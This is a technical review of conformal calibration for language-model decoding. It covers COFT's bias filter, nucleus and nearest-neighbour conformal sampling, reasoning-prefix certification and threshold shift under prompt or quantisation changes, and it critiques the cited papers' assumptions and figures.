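Fayyazi and colleagues illustrate the steps with the sentence "The nurse finished rounds and then he prepared the reports", in which the mask hides "he". The table shows the candidates for the token after "reports", with λ = 0.6 and τ = 0.06. The last column follows from the paper's numbers.

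| Next token | Original | Masked | Fused | Smaller of masked and fused | Probability after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| "and" | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| end of text | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| comma | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "before" | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "because" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

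The fused probabilities of the four kept tokens sum to 0.80, so COFT divides each by 0.80. The word "before" misses the threshold by 0.01 and would have passed at τ = 0.05.

If COFT picks "and", the next candidates include "he", with probability 0.22 in the original version and 0.09 in the masked one, and "they", with 0.18 and 0.25. Fusion lowers "he" to 0.13 and raises "they" to 0.22. Both pass the filter, along with "the", "she" and "then". These five tokens have a total fused probability of 0.59, so rescaling raises "he" back to 0.22 and "they" to 0.37. COFT therefore makes "they" about twice as likely as in the original version without making "he" any less likely.

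### The assumptions about calibration

Two of the assumptions behind COFT's per-token guarantee concern the decoding policy. Assumption A2 requires the calibration and test contexts, each a prompt with a generated prefix, to be exchangeable under the deployed policy. Assumption A4 requires the calibration contexts to come from COFT's own rollouts, with unchanged sampling settings. Remark B.14 lists remedies for when these conditions are broken, including recalibration and corrections such as the density-ratio bound. The paper's closing section on limitations mentions exchangeability only between prompts, so someone who relies on that section could miss these requirements and remedies.

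*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a method that filters groups of sampled answers. Its exchangeability condition covers the sampled generations and any randomness in the scores.

Two details of COFT's policy must be set before calibration. The first is the fusion weight λ, because changing it changes both the scores and the sampled text. For LLaMA-2-13B, Fayyazi and colleagues select λ = 0.60 in one analysis and report a mean selected value of 0.41 across tasks in another. Thresholds calibrated at one value do not carry over to the other.

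The second is the order of top-p and the filter. The experiments use top-p at 0.9, but the published algorithm samples directly from the tokens the filter keeps and has no top-p step. In the nurse example, the comma stays if top-p comes first, but if top-p follows the filter, it also drops the comma, because the other three tokens already have 92.5 percent of the probability.

### How the filter changes later prefixes

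Suppose a user calibrates COFT on rollouts sampled from the base model with the original prompt, at temperature 1 and without top-p. In the nurse example, a quarter of these rollouts continue "reports" with a token that COFT would reject. Their scores at every later position enter the calibration set, although the deployed decoder never reaches those prefixes. The remaining prefixes also appear in the wrong proportions. The continuation "and he" occurs in 5.1 percent of base model rollouts and 5.2 percent of COFT rollouts, while "and they" occurs in 4.1 percent and 8.9 percent, respectively.

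The next scores depend on these prefixes, because the model reads the generated text in both versions. After "they", it will probably favour "their" over "his" a few words later. Fayyazi and colleagues argue that sharing the prefix keeps the fairness check active even after a biased token, since any disagreement between the versions raises the scores. But a shared prefix can also remove the disagreement. Once the rollout contains "he", the masked version also contains a male pronoun, and both versions may give "his" a high probability. The scores are then low even though the text is gendered. A calibration set with too many such prefixes will misrepresent COFT's scores in deployment.

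In the other worked example, the mismatch is larger after a single step. The prompt describes police stopping a Latino driver for a broken taillight and asks who probably received a ticket. The base model answers "the Latino driver" with probability 0.38. The masked version gives that answer a probability of only 0.05, so COFT rejects it. At least 38 percent of base-model rollouts therefore begin with an answer that COFT never outputs. The probability of "the driver" rises from 0.22 in the base model to 0.53 under COFT, a density ratio of 2.4. If all misses at the next position follow "the driver", the miss rate under COFT will be 2.4 times the rate estimated from base-model rollouts.

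Coverage may also rise, because the filter removes improbable tokens, which tends to keep the text predictable and the scores low. A threshold from base-model rollouts would then be more lenient than necessary. In the taillight example, the filter rejects the base model's most probable answer, and the scores after its replacements could be higher or lower. The user cannot tell which without scoring prefixes that COFT generated.

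Experiments on structured output, where a grammar determines which tokens are valid, provide evidence that masking tokens can change later content. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, forced models to answer in a fixed data format. In one example the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, whose solution is 14. The total probability of the valid tokens never exceeded 0.53 and was almost zero at the start, because the model would normally have begun with prose. After the forced formatting tokens, the model wrote 27, an intermediate value. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the formatted answer with that draft in context, it gave 14 a probability close to 1.

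On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra reasoning in the draft, so the gain overstates the harm from masking alone. COFT's filter is also milder than a grammar because it keeps the most probable tokens on which the two versions agree.

### Discarding the rollouts that fail the filter

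A user might try to correct a calibration set of base-model rollouts by discarding those that contain a rejected token. This worked in the earlier top-p example because the kept probability was the same at every step and every surviving rollout had the same weight. With a real filter, the kept probability varies. Reddy and colleagues show that a mask multiplies the probability of each valid text by 1/(K₁K₂…K_T), where K_t is the total probability of the tokens that the mask keeps at step t. The corrected set therefore contains too few rollouts with many steps where K_t is small.

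*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example where this error is large. The base model writes strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely, and a grammar permits 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The masked decoder chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at the first step. After a 0, only zeros are valid, so it writes 00000 half the time. Among base-model rollouts that satisfy the grammar, 00000 makes up only 1/17, or 5.9 percent.

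Suppose 00000 has a higher nonconformity score than every other string. The 90th percentile of the surviving scores then lies below its score, so calibrating on survivors for 90 percent coverage gives 50 percent coverage with the masked decoder. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that masking one token at a time differs from conditioning the model on a valid final text. Exact conditioning would also weight each candidate token by the probability that the model will complete a valid text after it.

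COFT does not constrain the final text, but its kept probability varies in the same way. It was 0.80 after "reports" and 0.59 after "and". Fusion changes the probabilities further, so the surviving rollouts would need weights to correct for both effects.

### What the fallback does to a rollout

The fallback has a large effect on the few prefixes where it acts. Suppose the original and masked versions agree, and the most likely token has a probability of only 0.05. No token reaches the threshold of 0.06, so COFT always writes the most likely one, which makes rollouts with this continuation 20 times as common as under the base model. The fallback token is also outside the certified set, and Fayyazi and colleagues exclude it from their claim that COFT emits only certified tokens.

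The filter left no token to choose from at 0.4 percent of steps on CrowS-Pairs, 0.7 percent on BBQ and LongFormQA, and 0.9 percent on BOLD. (CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and BOLD test social bias or toxicity, and LongFormQA tests long answers.) An external detector flagged between 0 and 4.1 percent of the fallback tokens used at these steps as toxic, so the fallbacks added little to total toxicity.

The same measurements give the share of affected prompts as only 0.3 to 0.8 percent, below the share of affected steps on every dataset. If one empty set is enough for a prompt to count, both figures can be right only if the affected rollouts are longer than average and contain many fallbacks. Rollouts of twice the average length, for example, would need fallbacks at roughly 55 to 70 percent of their steps. If empty sets instead occurred independently at 0.7 percent of steps, about 83 percent of 256-token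 rollouts would contain at least one. The two cases call for different calibration, because clustered fallbacks would mean that a small group of prompts behaves quite unlike the rest, while independent ones would influence the later prefixes of most long rollouts. Base-model rollouts would not represent either case.

### What the experiments measured

Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on open-weight models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with top-p 0.9, temperature 1.0 and at most 256 tokens in the standard setting. On LLaMA-2-13B, the rate of biased decisions on BBQ fell from 27 to 14 percent, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 47.9 to 47.5 percent. Adding the filter to fusion lowered the average bias score across six bias datasets from 0.149 to 0.129.

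Each dataset's thresholds come from a calibration pool of 10 to 15 percent of its data. Each threshold covers a bin of eight positions, so 256 tokens need 32 thresholds. The next table shows the resulting error rates, averaged over six models, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Target miscoverage | Measured miscoverage | Reported set size as a share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
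| 0.02 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 ± 0.006 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.107 ± 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 0.15 | 0.158 ± 0.012 | 0.148 |
| 0.20 | 0.207 ± 0.014 | 0.179 |

Measured miscoverage is slightly above the target at all five levels. Each excess is at most one standard deviation, and the five results probably share much of their data, so chance could explain the pattern. These figures come from a held-out set that is exchangeable with the calibration data, so they don't measure the effect of generating the calibration prefixes with a different policy.

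The reported set sizes grow with α, but they should shrink, because a higher α lowers q and raises τ, so fewer tokens pass. They are also impossibly large for the thresholds in the worked examples. At most 16 tokens can each have a probability of 0.06 or more, which is 0.05 percent of LLaMA-2's 32,000-token vocabulary, but the table reports 10.5 percent at α = 0.10. The column may be mislabeled or wrongly scaled, and the miscoverage figures may still be correct, but readers cannot use this table to judge how restrictive the filter was.

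In one experiment, Fayyazi and colleagues tested a mismatch between calibration and test prompts. They calibrated COFT for 90 percent coverage on one set of prompts. Coverage was 91 percent on similar prompts, 88 percent on prompts in a different style and 87 percent on prompts about different topics. COFT generated the rollouts in both calibration and testing. They did not deliberately calibrate on base-model rollouts in any experiment, so they argue for their warning but do not measure the loss of coverage. They could measure this loss by calibrating one threshold on base-model rollouts and another on COFT rollouts from the same prompts, deploying each, and comparing coverage on fresh rollouts.

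### Where the proof and the procedure differ

The proof in the paper's appendix uses the rank argument correctly. It takes one score from each calibration context at a given step and assumes these scores are exchangeable with the deployed score. But the calibration formula in the main text pools the scores from all steps, and the implementation pools them within bins of eight positions. The pooled scores include several from the same rollout, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that observations grouped this way are not individually exchangeable.

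The drawback of pooling follows from a result in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023). The result assumes that the groups are exchangeable, as are the observations within each group. Here a group is one rollout's scores within a bin. The method gives each of K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divides it equally among the group's scores, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to a score of infinity. The finite-sample correction therefore depends on the number of rollouts, not the number of tokens.

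With 20 rollouts and eight scores from each, ordinary pooling treats the data as 160 separate examples and takes the 145th smallest score for a 90 percent target, while the method of Lee and colleagues takes the 152nd. Their theorem guarantees only 145/168, or 86.3 percent, coverage with the 145th score. With 100 rollouts, the guarantee for ordinary pooling rises to 89.2 percent, so the shortfall is small once a bin contains scores from a few hundred rollouts.

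Tokens in a rollout have a fixed order, so the scores within a bin are not exchangeable. Shuffling the scores makes them exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen position in the bin. For example, the error rate in the first bin could be 45 percent at the first position and 5 percent at each of the other seven, for an average of 10 percent. The paper claims coverage at every step, which a shared threshold does not provide.

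*Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of methods for different kinds of data, describes a simple alternative of drawing one observation from each group and applying the ordinary procedure. For COFT, this would mean using one randomly chosen token per rollout in each bin. This discards seven eighths of the scores and still controls only the average over the bin. A guarantee for each position requires a separate threshold for each one.

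The proof also refers to a true next token, but the paper does not explain where that token comes from when COFT has written the prefix. It cannot be the token that COFT wrote next, because that token passes the filter unless the fallback chose it. Measured miscoverage at the deployed threshold would then equal the rate of empty sets, which is below 1 percent, but the table reports 10.7 percent. The scored tokens and their prefixes could instead come from reference texts. In that case COFT did not write the prefixes, so the calibration data violates assumption A2 even though no base model was involved.

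Methods that judge whole answers do not need a true token at every step. *Conf-Gen* (2026) can use human ratings without a reference answer and requires exchangeability only between whole generated sequences. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* keeps the reference answer but limits its guarantee to prompts for which a sampled answer matches the reference. COFT's whole-rollout threshold, based on the largest token score, still needs a definition of the correct text.

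The procedure also does not specify how to obtain the first threshold. COFT needs τ to generate the calibration rollouts from which τ is computed. Starting with base-model rollouts is what remark B.14 warns against, and a second round of calibration on COFT rollouts will generally change τ and therefore the policy.

### The density-ratio bound at 256 tokens

One of the paper's remedies keeps the base-model rollouts and accepts the ratio bound's weaker guarantee that miscoverage is at most ρα. The bound looks useful in the prompt experiment. Fayyazi and colleagues estimate maximum ratios of 1.3 for the change of style and 1.4 for the change of topic, which guarantee coverage of at least 87 and 86 percent, each one point below the measured value. They do not explain how they estimated the ratios, which seem low for two sets of prompts that differ in style. But the ratio in this experiment does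 not grow with the length of the text, because COFT generates the rollouts for both sets of prompts and the token probabilities cancel.

They do not cancel when the base model generates the calibration rollouts. In the nurse example, the prefix ending in "and they" already has a ratio of 2.1 after two tokens, so the bound on miscoverage at the next step is at least 21 percent. In the taillight example, the bound is at least 24 percent after one token.

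For longer texts, the filter alone, without fusion, can make the bound uninformative. If the filter keeps 97 percent of the probability at each step, the ratio reaches 10 after 76 tokens, and at α = 0.10 the bound then allows 100 percent miscoverage. If it keeps 99 percent, this takes 230 tokens. To keep the bound below 100 percent after 256 tokens, the filter must discard less than 0.9 percent of the probability per step on average, and this must hold for every rollout, because ρ is the largest ratio. To keep the bound at 20 percent, the filter may discard only about 0.27 percent per step. Some of the long-answer experiments allow 1,024 tokens, and at that length the filter must discard less than about 0.22 percent per step just to keep the bound below 100 percent. In the nurse example, the filter discarded 20 percent at one step and 41 percent at the next.

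A single fallback like the one described above multiplies the ratio by 20, which is enough to make the bound useless. The ratio can be infinite if the base-model rollouts used top-p. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.03 in the original version and 0.12 in the masked one. With λ = 0.6, its fused probability is about 0.07, so it passes COFT's filter. But top-p may exclude it in the original version, and then no base-model rollout contains it at that point.

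### The cost of recalibration

Recalibration under the deployed policy, the paper's other remedy, needs little computation. Fayyazi and colleagues measured 108 tokens per second for COFT on LLaMA-2-13B and 120 for ordinary decoding. At those speeds, 1,000 rollouts of 256 tokens take about 39 minutes with COFT and 35 minutes with ordinary decoding.

Labeling takes the most work. Those 1,000 rollouts contain 256,000 positions, each of which needs a true next token. Drawing one position per rollout from each of the 32 bins reduces the number to 32,000. Rollouts from the unconstrained model may already have labels, but these give the true next token for prefixes that COFT may never write. The user can reuse a label only if the same prompt and prefix appear in a COFT rollout, and such matches become rare after the first few tokens.

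## Token thresholds calibrated on human text and used on generated text

COFT's proof leaves the true next token undefined, which is also a problem for most methods that set thresholds on single tokens. These methods usually calibrate by feeding the model a human-written passage and scoring the token the writer used at each position. In deployment, the model conditions on its own earlier tokens instead, so the calibration prefixes come from a different policy, that of human writers.

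Exact density ratios are not available because nobody can compute the probability that human writers would produce a given prefix. A classifier that separates human from generated prefixes could estimate the ratio, but the more accurate it is, the less the two distributions overlap. On an equal mix of the two sources, a classifier's accuracy is at most (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance. If a classifier is 90 percent accurate, d is at least 0.8, and at α = 0.10 the bound α + d is at least 0.9.

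The true loss of coverage could be much smaller, because it depends only on the scores. But computing a score requires a correct next token, and no dataset records one for a prefix the model has just generated.

### Conformal nucleus sampling

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) asked whether the set of words kept by top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, contains the correct next word as often as p suggests. If p is 0.9, the set should contain it 90 percent of the time. To calibrate p, they scored each word by the total probability of all words at least as likely as that word. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the third word scores 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.95.

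1. Run the model over human-written sentences and score the actual next word at every position.
2. Sort the positions by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, and divide them into ten equal bins.
3. In each bin, take the conformal quantile of the scores as the threshold q.
4. During generation, compute the entropy at each step and use the q of the matching bin as p.

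Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to OPT, a family of open-weight models, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They calibrated on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, containing 245,923 positions. At every confidence level, the threshold had to be higher than the level itself. They concluded that the models are overconfident, especially at low entropy, and that the overconfidence grows moderately with model size.

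The thresholds alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose a model gives its top word a probability of 0.96 at every position and that word is correct 96 percent of the time. The model is calibrated, but the top word's score is 0.96, so the threshold for 90 percent coverage is also 0.96 and the model counts as overconfident. The score includes the correct word's full probability, which raises the threshold most when one word has most of the probability. Larger models could therefore have higher thresholds just because they concentrate more probability on their top word.

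Ravfogel and colleagues also checked coverage directly and found that, within entropy bins, top-p sets at 0.9 did not contain the correct word at the expected 90 percent rate. But the average shortfall may be small. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) reports 89.1 and 89.5 percent coverage for two OPT models on human-written web text.

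To test generation, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the 350-million-parameter model 1,000 prompts of 35 words from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and let it write up to 200 tokens. The contexts differed from the calibration text in three ways. Their topics and style came from the wider web rather than Wikipedia. They were longer, since the calibration sentences averaged about 25 tokens and every generated token followed at least 35 words. And the model rather than a person wrote everything after the prompt. The researchers evaluated only text quality. On MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, calibrated sampling scored 0.933 and ordinary top-p 0.920. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference, they scored 0.840 and 0.843, respectively.

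Ravfogel and colleagues' discussion of exchangeability focuses on the dependence between neighbouring words. They cite a result that conformal prediction loses little coverage on a stationary sequence whose distant parts are nearly independent. They also repeated the calibration with one randomly chosen token per sentence and got similar thresholds. This is good evidence that dependence within a sentence did little harm, but it doesn't show how the thresholds perform on generated prefixes, because people wrote all the text in both calibrations.

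Separate thresholds for each entropy bin give some protection. If every bin has 90 percent coverage, average coverage stays at 90 percent even when generated text falls into the bins in different proportions than human text. This protection fails if the distribution of scores within a bin changes. For example, a model that has begun to repeat a phrase may assign nearly all probability to repeating it again, where a person would write something else. If such text makes up most of the low-entropy bin, so that coverage there falls to 70 percent, and that bin contains 90 percent of generated positions, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 72 percent.

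### Retrieving similar contexts

Ulmer and colleagues replace the ten bins with a separate calibration set for each generated token, built from earlier contexts in which the model was in a similar internal state.

1. Before deployment, the model reads human-written reference text. At each position, the method stores the decoder's hidden state (the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities) and the score of the actual next token.
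2. At each generation step, the method finds the 100 stored states nearest to the current one.
3. Each neighbour gets the weight exp(−D/τ), where D is its squared distance from the current state and τ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. The weighted quantile of the neighbours' scores is the threshold. The deployed token has weight 1 and a score of infinity, as in the method of Barber and colleagues.
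5. The decoder samples from the tokens that the threshold admits.

The fourth step makes the prediction set larger in unfamiliar contexts. For 90 percent coverage, if the neighbours' weights sum to less than 9, the threshold is infinite and the set contains the whole vocabulary. With 100 neighbours at equal distances, this happens when the squared distance exceeds about 2.4τ.

Ulmer and colleagues tested two sizes of the translation model M2M100 and two sizes of OPT. They calibrated OPT on Wikipedia and tested it on OpenWebText. They fed human reference tokens into the decoder in every test. The table gives coverage in percent, with the average set size as a percentage of the vocabulary in brackets. The target was 90 percent.

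| Task and model size | Top-p | Entropy bins | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 400 million | 92.1 (48) | 99.5 (94) | 83.3 (17) |
| German to English, 1.2 billion | 83.4 (38) | 99.9 (99) | 88.7 (25) |
| Japanese to English, 400 million | 92.6 (54) | 99.5 (96) | 84.7 (18) |
| Japanese to English, 1.2 billion | 79.6 (42) | 100.0 (99) | 89.0 (30) |
| Web text, 350 million | 89.1 (5) | 99.1 (90) | 94.3 (17) |
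| Web text, 1.3 billion | 89.5 (5) | 99.1 (88) | 95.4 (20) |

For translation, the table shows that the nearest-neighbour method's coverage was between 1 and 7 points below the target, although Campos and colleagues write in their survey that the method keeps the desired coverage in both tasks. Ulmer and colleagues found that raising τ further made the sets too large to be useful. On web text the method exceeded the target, but its sets were three to four times as large as those of ordinary top-p.

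On web text, the nearest-neighbour method's advantage is that it spreads errors more evenly than top-p. Ulmer and colleagues grouped predictions by set size and compared the lowest coverage in any group. For the larger OPT model, it was 83 percent with nearest neighbours and zero with top-p. A small group can reach zero by chance, but the smaller model's lowest coverage was also higher with nearest neighbours, at 80 percent against 71 percent.

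The entropy-bin results are unexpected because a 90 percent threshold should not cover 99 percent of matching data. The score is one likely cause. In a bin where the model is nearly always right, most scores above q belong to positions where the top word was correct and had a probability higher than q. Top-p sampling always keeps the top word, so it covers these positions too. These bins also have thresholds close to 1. If q is 0.9999 and the top word has a probability of 0.98, the set may need thousands of unlikely words to reach q. The interaction between the score and top-p may therefore explain part of the large gap in set size between the two calibrated methods.

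### Artificial noise as a test of shift

Ulmer and colleagues also simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the model's internal vectors. They left the input tokens unchanged, so they could still measure coverage against the correct next token in the reference. As the noise increased, entropy-bin calibration ended up returning the whole vocabulary. On web text, ordinary top-p lost coverage even at the lowest noise level, because its sets hardly changed in size. The nearest-neighbour sets grew, and their coverage stayed close to the target.

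This shows that retrieval can respond to an unfamiliar internal state, but the model's own mistakes can be harder to detect. If a translation drops the word "not", the prefix is still fluent, and its hidden state may lie close to many stored states from correct sentences. In that case, the threshold computed from those neighbours is low, although the prefix already contradicts the source. A generated mistake also changes what the next words should be, which noise does not do because it leaves the human prefix intact.

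Ulmer and colleagues write that coverage cannot be measured in free generation, so they measured only quality there. For German to English with the smaller model, BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation, was 27.65 with nearest neighbours and 27.63 with top-p. But they sampled at temperature 0.1 in the translation experiments, where the top token is nearly always chosen whichever other tokens are in the set, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the sets.

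### Weights that depend on the data

The coverage-gap bound assumes fixed weights, but the nearest-neighbour weights depend on both the stored examples and the current context. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge this departure from the proof. Barber and colleagues explain that their bound still holds for data-dependent weights if each total variation distance compares distributions conditional on the weights. The gap is then at most the expected value of the weighted sum of these distances.

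Conditioning on the weights can make the bound useless when it compares whole examples. The weights encode how far each stored state lies from the current one. If the current example is swapped with one of its neighbours, the distances to the other neighbours no longer match the weights, so the swap is easy to detect and the total variation distance can be 1. This can happen even if the data were exchangeable before conditioning, when fixed weights would guarantee a gap of zero.

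The version of the bound that compares only scores is more promising. Barber and colleagues make no assumption about the joint distribution of the data, so the same conditioning works for scores. A swap matters only if it noticeably changes the distribution of the score sequence. If all 100 neighbours have weight 0.5 and each conditional distance between the score sequences is 0.05, the gap is at most 50/51 × 0.05, or 4.9 percentage points. This matches the idea behind retrieval, that similar hidden states have similar score distributions.

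Nobody can verify the value of 0.05 for generated prefixes, because their scores are undefined without a correct next token. Ulmer and colleagues describe the penalty in their bound as hard to estimate even for human text. They also express it using the distance between single examples. The bound from Barber and colleagues uses up to twice that distance for independent examples, and tokens from one passage are not independent. Measured coverage on human text is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

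### Next-token sets since 2025

Later work on next-token sets has made them smaller or improved their coverage of rare words, but it still calibrates on reference text. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) removed tokens that almost never occur from the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, and sharpened the remaining probabilities. On a question-answering dataset, where the correct token was always the first token of a reference answer, this reduced the average set from 847 tokens to 4.3, with 89.7 percent coverage. With the same settings, coverage on Wikipedia text was 88.4 percent, and recalibration raised it to 90.1 percent. This comparison measures a change of domain between two human-written sources.

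The preprint's other results warrant caution. When Kotla and Kotla only sharpened the probabilities, coverage fell to 76.4 percent. Conformal calibration should give about 90 percent with any fixed score, and with 3,000 calibration examples, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Kotla and Kotla may not have recomputed the threshold after changing the score.

*CoVeR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a search that keeps many partial sequences at once. It groups tokens with similar score distributions and sets a separate threshold for each group, so that common tokens do not determine the threshold for rare ones. Coverage means that the reference sequence survives every step of the search. As long as the reference has survived, its prefix is among those in the search, and the reference supplies the correct next token. Calibration on reference prefixes therefore fits this guarantee.

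A sampler has no such alternative path. Once it draws a token that differs from the reference, the reference no longer determines what should come next. The search's per-step guarantees still weaken with length. Chen and colleagues address this by jointly optimising the error rates for single steps and whole sequences, with a guarantee that approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows.

### Other definitions of a correct output

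A user who wants a guarantee for sampled text has to choose a coverage event that is defined for it. The choice determines what people must label and what 90 percent coverage means.

People could write the next word for generated prefixes. The guarantee would then be that the set contains the word a randomly chosen annotator would write. This keeps the token-level method, but a set can miss the annotator's word and still contain many good ones. After "The capital of France is", both "Paris" and "located" are reasonable. Annotators also need a rule for prefixes that contain a mistake, because the most natural next word may continue the mistake.

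When the human reference is a whole answer, the system can sample several complete answers, group those with the same meaning and compare the groups with the reference. This makes exact wording less important, but no threshold can recover an answer that the system never sampled. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether any sampled answer will match the reference. Among the questions the classifier accepts, coverage lies between 1 − α − r and 1 − r, where r is the share of accepted questions that have no match. With α = 0.10 and r = 0.15, coverage is between 75 and 85 percent. In experiments with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, average coverage was 74 percent among accepted questions and 65 percent overall.

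Two other papers address the same limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that the true answer is among the samples, and aims to control how often the model is right when it answers rather than abstains. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) uses calibration data to estimate the lowest error rate achievable with a given number of samples, and offers a guarantee only for error rates above it.

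For reasoning problems, a person or a program can mark each step the model wrote as right or wrong. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a risk score and keeps the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if the kept steps contain a marked error and 0 otherwise. The probability that the kept steps of a new solution contain such an error is then at most α.

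In one of their examples, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly works out that 32 water cards remain, but then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104. This step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the two steps before it. A second attempt from that point reaches the right total of 96. The guarantee covers the two kept steps but not the repaired ones.

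This approach calibrates on generated prefixes. It needs exchangeability only between whole solutions, which Cheung and colleagues obtain by fixing the model, the prompting procedure and the labelling rules. At α = 0.05, their method kept 97.2 percent of steps on an arithmetic dataset, compared with 95.8 percent when they accepted or rejected whole solutions. On school mathematics problems the figures were 81.6 and 77.9 percent, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. If a language model labels the errors, the guarantee applies to errors as that model labels them, even where its labels are wrong.

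*Conf-Gen*, which accepts human ratings in place of a reference, keeps the expected rating of the output at or above a chosen level. The user must judge enough calibration samples to know the result at every possible threshold, and the system needs an option to abstain when no threshold is safe. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a guarantee of at least one correct answer from a fixed generator, and uses a verifier's score to decide which answers to keep. These guarantees cover whole generated outputs, but they do not establish which tokens a decoder can safely choose partway through a sentence.

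It is not yet known whether thresholds calibrated on human text keep their token-level coverage on generated prefixes, but a modest experiment could answer this for one model. Annotators would write the next word after 1,000 generated prefixes, one from each of 1,000 prompts, and after 1,000 human prefixes of similar length and topic. They should supply the next word even for the human prefixes, because the original writer knew where the text was going. With coverage near 90 percent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 1.3 percentage points, so a five-point loss would be clearly visible.

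## Prompts, temperature and model versions changed after calibration

A generated prefix has no recorded next token to check against, but a person or an answer key can mark a finished answer right or wrong. Researchers who work with whole answers can therefore keep a threshold fixed, change other parts of the system and measure the new error rate.

### A new prompt template

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) examines a change of prompt template after calibration. It tests Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four options each. The system answers when it is confident and abstains otherwise. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the option the model selects, so a low score means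 high confidence. The target is an error rate of at most 10 percent among the answered questions.

They calibrate by checking 100 candidate thresholds and choosing the most permissive one whose 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the budget. In their standard protocol, they set the threshold on half of the questions and test it on the other half, over 500 random splits. They calibrated on a default template with worked examples, then switched to a template written in formal academic language or one that asks for explicit reasoning steps.

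| Template | Errors among answers, old threshold | Questions answered | Errors among answers, recalibrated | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal template did no harm, but the reasoning template doubled the accepted error rate. Recalibration brought the rate back under the budget, but the system then answered only about a third of the questions.

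Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template raises entropy, so scores rise even on correct answers and the old threshold lets through questions on which the model is unsure. This accounts for only part of the result. Higher scores made the system answer less often at the fixed threshold, but they do not by themselves make its answers worse. The error rate rose because answers with a given score were wrong more often than before. Reweighting the old calibration data would not have fixed this change in the relation between score and correctness. After recalibration, the system declined some questions that it had answered under the old threshold, and roughly 36 percent of those earlier answers were wrong.

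Even with the default template, the error rate on the test half exceeded 10 percent in 11 percent of splits, about twice as often as intended. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. Two other likely causes are that picking the most permissive of 100 candidate thresholds gives many chances for one to pass by luck, and that the test half adds its own noise. Neither could produce an average error rate of 20.3 percent. The identical results for the formal template are harder to explain, since each calibration takes its candidate thresholds from its own scores, and the paper does not report how much the results varied across splits for this test.

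### Weight precision and question difficulty

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. When Salem and colleagues went from 16 to 4 bits, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 75.6 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 29.4 to 5.8 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size. Average error rates stayed below 10 percent, but the researchers recalibrated at each precision, so the experiment does not measure how the old threshold would have performed. They recommend recalibrating after any change of precision.

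One experiment kept the threshold fixed while changing the difficulty of the questions. With difficulty defined by another model's score, a threshold calibrated on easy questions gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 23.3 percent on hard ones. With difficulty defined by Qwen's own score, the same threshold rejected every hard question, so it made no errors, but this result follows almost directly from how difficulty was defined.

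In a milder shift, calibration used equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. Qwen's error rate averaged 9.9 percent, just within the budget, but exceeded the budget in 47 percent of trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty group reduced that share to zero. Much of such a gain can come from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues compared their full hierarchical method with a single threshold set to answer the same number of questions, the two protected the groups about equally well in five of six settings.

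### Temperature and the number of samples

The scores in these experiments use the model's probabilities for fixed options before temperature is applied, so sampling temperature does not affect them. Other systems compute scores from temperature-adjusted probabilities or from agreement among sampled answers, and those scores change with temperature.

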